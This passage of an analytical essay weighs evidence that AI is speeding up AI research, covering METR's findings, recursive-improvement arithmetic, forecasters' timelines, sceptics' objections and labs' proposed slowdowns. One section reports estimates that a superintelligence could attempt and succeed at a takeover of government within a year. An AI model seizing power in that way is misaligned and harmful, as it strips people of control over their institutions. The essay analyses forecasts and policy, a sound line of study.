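A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much larger. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

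1. Capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of theirs. If each normally contributes half and training compute keeps to its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3.
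2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of each. Getting 2 to 3 times the output without extra computing then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps rising. Cotra's estimate for October 2026 is about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

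A tenfold uplift in this sense is much better than ten times as many staff, who would duplicate one another's work and spend time in meetings. Cotra compares it to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 12 times. If the acceleration reinforces itself this strongly, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls that extrapolation naive, but she considers METR's findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

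### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. A company with such an AI would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their version of AGI, a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster.

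They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9). That would put events about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, in whose own reports the world had until then been behind. Starting from the 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

The speed-up surprised their model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which favoured fast progress, its forecast from August implied less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore used several methods, with these results for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

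| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in researchers' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the old model and keep only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

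The last method is the least convincing. When a model gives an observation less than a 4 percent chance, the few simulated futures that match it are those with the most extreme inputs, and their dates are no more reliable than the model. Requiring the simulated futures to also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May made the dates later. The authors say their analysis of why the model failed is very preliminary.

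An alternative is to doubt the measurement. A 4 percent chance means odds of 1 to 24, so to raise it to an even chance, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if the 1.7-fold speed-up is real as if it is not. The evidence is probably not that strong, since reasonable changes of method can cut the estimate to 1.1. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and argues that people who were shocked in November should have updated their forecasts sooner.

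Paul Christiano also made forecasts for the next year. He heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and had recently joined that company's board, though he spoke as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate of a one in three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for an actual takeover. If a takeover could happen only with such a system, the 10% and one in three figures would imply about a three in ten chance that the system, once built, would attempt a takeover and succeed. He may not have made both estimates on the same assumptions, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

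Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, had revised his own forecast that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expects it by 2030. He gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason, since AI research also has many results that a computer can check.

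Mowshowitz (2026) also took METR's findings seriously but did not go so far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Do diminishing returns stop the explosion?

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most developed version of an old objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). An intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue through many generations of machines, but in most fields good ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that some step in the process may not speed up, and that large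 increases in computing have often produced only modest gains in performance, as in chess.

Returns do diminish, as the objection says, but the feedback model already includes this, and its outcome depends on how fast they diminish. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some 21 times. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. So research had high returns even in the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. Chip progress did not become explosive because better chips did not replace the engineers who designed them.

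This reply does not settle the matter for AI software, where most estimates of r are much closer to 1. It also does not answer Thorstad's point about performance. A doubling of S may mean only that the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally clever researcher, and a million competent researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That gives some support to those who expect an explosion, but Anthropic redacted the details, and one year is short compared with the many generations in Thorstad's argument.

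### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, before METR's assessment, Naam acknowledged in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI already helps to improve AI, but he estimated that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He argued that companies were keeping up their pace only by spending exponentially more on research, and that better AI might be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

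METR's findings are direct evidence against the last claim, at least at one company. They do not refute the rest, because a loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself. A simple calculation, which is not Naam's own, illustrates this. Let g be the share of current progress due to AI's help. Total progress is then 1/(1 − g) times what people would have managed alone, and the loop sustains itself only when g reaches 1. If the loop must become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, g is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.11 to 1.25. A speed-up of 1.7 implies a g of about 0.41. On these figures, the loop was considerably stronger than Naam thought, but it still had to become more than twice as strong to sustain itself.

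Whether it gets there depends on the trend, and one year of faster progress shows little about that. As with the time horizons, the results so far would look much the same whether progress jumped once to a faster steady rate or is still accelerating. METR would have to find a clearly larger speed-up next time to tell the two apart.

### Experiments and the supply of chips

A month after METR finished its work, the economist Karthik Tadepalli withdrew much of his earlier support for its conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out computing for training as a major cause of the acceleration, but not computing for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing, so Anthropic probably did. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubling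 the computing for experiments relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift assumes that this computing stayed on its trend.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls, in which people at Anthropic added emoji to a message to report how much AI raised their productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the relevant quantity serial labour acceleration. It is 4 if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have its technical staff do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the figure were really 7, Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. The calculation assumes that output grows as the square root of the number of researchers, so making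 each one 7 times as fast is worth having 49 times as many.

OpenAI asked its researchers nearly the same question. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same arithmetic, the headcount figure implies an acceleration of about 1.3 times, the square root of 1/0.6. This makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Combined with the 1.24 from extra experiments, the total is a little under 1.4, which would explain METR's figure for all developers but not the 1.9 for Anthropic.

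The OpenAI survey probably understates the total effect of AI, because the researchers it surveyed compared the newest models with an older model rather than with no AI. They also don't work at Anthropic. METR saw internal evidence about the causes, which Tadepalli could not see. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was higher than the survey implies, but not by much. Unless Anthropic publishes its spending on experiments, outsiders have little basis for choosing between his explanation and METR's.

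The need for experiments also changes the feedback model. If labour and experiments matter equally and the chips are fixed, doubling the ability of AI researchers raises output by a factor of only √2. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, and the threshold for an explosion rises from r = 1 to r = 2. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26 percent longer than the last. Eth and Davidson replied to this kind of objection that researchers could work around a shortage of chips, for example by running smaller experiments. Better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which brings the threshold back down. But neither remedy helps much if experiments have to be as large as the systems they are meant to improve.

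Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery. Its public models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI six months earlier, but by November its Gemini 4 models were competing with the best. Its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If help from AI were already determining which laboratory leads, one with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. But it is easier to catch up than to lead, and Tadepalli allows that DeepMind may still lag in its unreleased models.

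### Skills that a laboratory cannot teach

People also disagree about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In the AI Futures Model it is one more stage of AI research. Tadepalli objects that many people who expect AGI late have always disputed this step. They think an AI needs data from medicine, management, law or politics that no amount of research inside a data centre can produce. METR's findings concern the automation of AI research, so they give these people no reason to change their minds.

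*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives the best reply. Patel concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 cannot edit his videos, but he argues that learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also worked for writing and images. The first reasoning models trained on school mathematics and simple programming and later became useful in many fields. An automated researcher that discovers a better way to learn might therefore improve performance at jobs it has never studied.

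He also questions whether better data requires experts from each field. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, than better model designs did. Public data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without knowing medicine or law.

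That study covers only the early stage of training, where the goal is easy to measure. The researcher Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can improve on without cheating. Patel suggests general measures, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, but a good score on such a test would not show that the AI could run a hospital ward. METR's staff had also found none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful, which suggests that models were still poor at the part of the job Wu considers hardest. Patel's argument makes it plausible that skill in AI research would spread to other work, but does not show that this would happen within a year.

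### A sceptic who gives the explosion one chance in five

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for later dates, combines several of these objections. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued that software alone is unlikely to produce an explosion because progress also needs far more computing and data, and that the skills people find easy may be the hardest to automate. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives his median date for full automation as 2040. By 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

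Kokotajlo, Erdil's opponent in that debate, expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. They differ much less in these probabilities than in their median dates. Full automation is also a different event from superintelligence, since it includes physical work that a superhuman researcher in a data centre could not do immediately.

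Erdil's numbers also imply that the yearly risk of an explosion is higher before 2029 than after. A 20 percent chance in just over two years is about 10 percent a year. If an explosion would bring full automation soon afterwards, going from 20 percent at the start of 2029 to 50 percent in 2040 takes only about 4 percent a year. This would make sense if spending on AI could not keep growing at its current rate for long, because each year of such growth gives the feedback another chance to start.

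The philosopher Dan Williams thinks this is typical of careful sceptics. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he argues that the best objections show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven or less dramatic than enthusiasts expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction. He sympathises with the sceptics but finds none of their arguments decisive. His conclusion fits the views of Tadepalli and Naam, who both accept that AI speeds up AI research. It fits Thorstad's argument less well, because if returns diminish fast enough, they would prevent an intelligence explosion rather than slow it.

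### Forecasts that change what they predict

Nearly all the forecasts for 2027 are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, as does Christiano in his one-in-three estimate, though they all want a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect the results from theft, partly because if China stole a superintelligence during the explosion, the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Such forecasts are also warnings, and if people act on them, the event may not happen when predicted. Von Foerster's forecast was likewise a warning, and it came with a call for smaller families.

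By the end of November 2026, laboratory leaders were proposing slowdowns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes each limit.

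A fixed wait would greatly slow an explosion. If r = 2, the first doubling takes 12 months, and research stops for three months after each doubling, then ten doublings take 70 months instead of 40. More importantly, the total time for all further doublings no longer has a finite limit, because each one takes at least three months however capable the AI becomes. A company might keep working with its older models during the wait, which would weaken the effect.

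These proposals were not yet rules, and competition could keep them from becoming rules. Anthropic has said, according to Tom's Hardware, that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Forecasting a near date can even speed up development, because it attracts investors and gives each laboratory a reason to hurry if it believes that the first to automate research will win. According to a post reproduced with Naam's essay, Noam Brown of OpenAI called models that can do AI research the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell.

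It is still possible to make an accurate public forecast of an event that responds to forecasts. Herbert Simon, whose prediction about chess was thirty years too early, proved a version of this for elections in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954). Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is half of whatever probability forecasters publish. If they publish 60 percent, there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown, and the true probability falls to

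0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 percent.

If forecasters publish 48 percent, the chance of a slowdown is 24 percent and the true probability is 48 percent, so the forecast is right. Real forecasters do not know how governments and companies will react to their forecasts, so they prefer to give dates that assume no reaction.

Dates that assume no substantial slowdown can be impossible to score. If two laboratories each wait 90 days and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the AI Futures Project could say that its condition failed, and Tadepalli could say that the AI would not have arrived by then anyway. To avoid that argument, forecasters would have to define a substantial slowdown in advance and publish a second probability that includes the chance of one.
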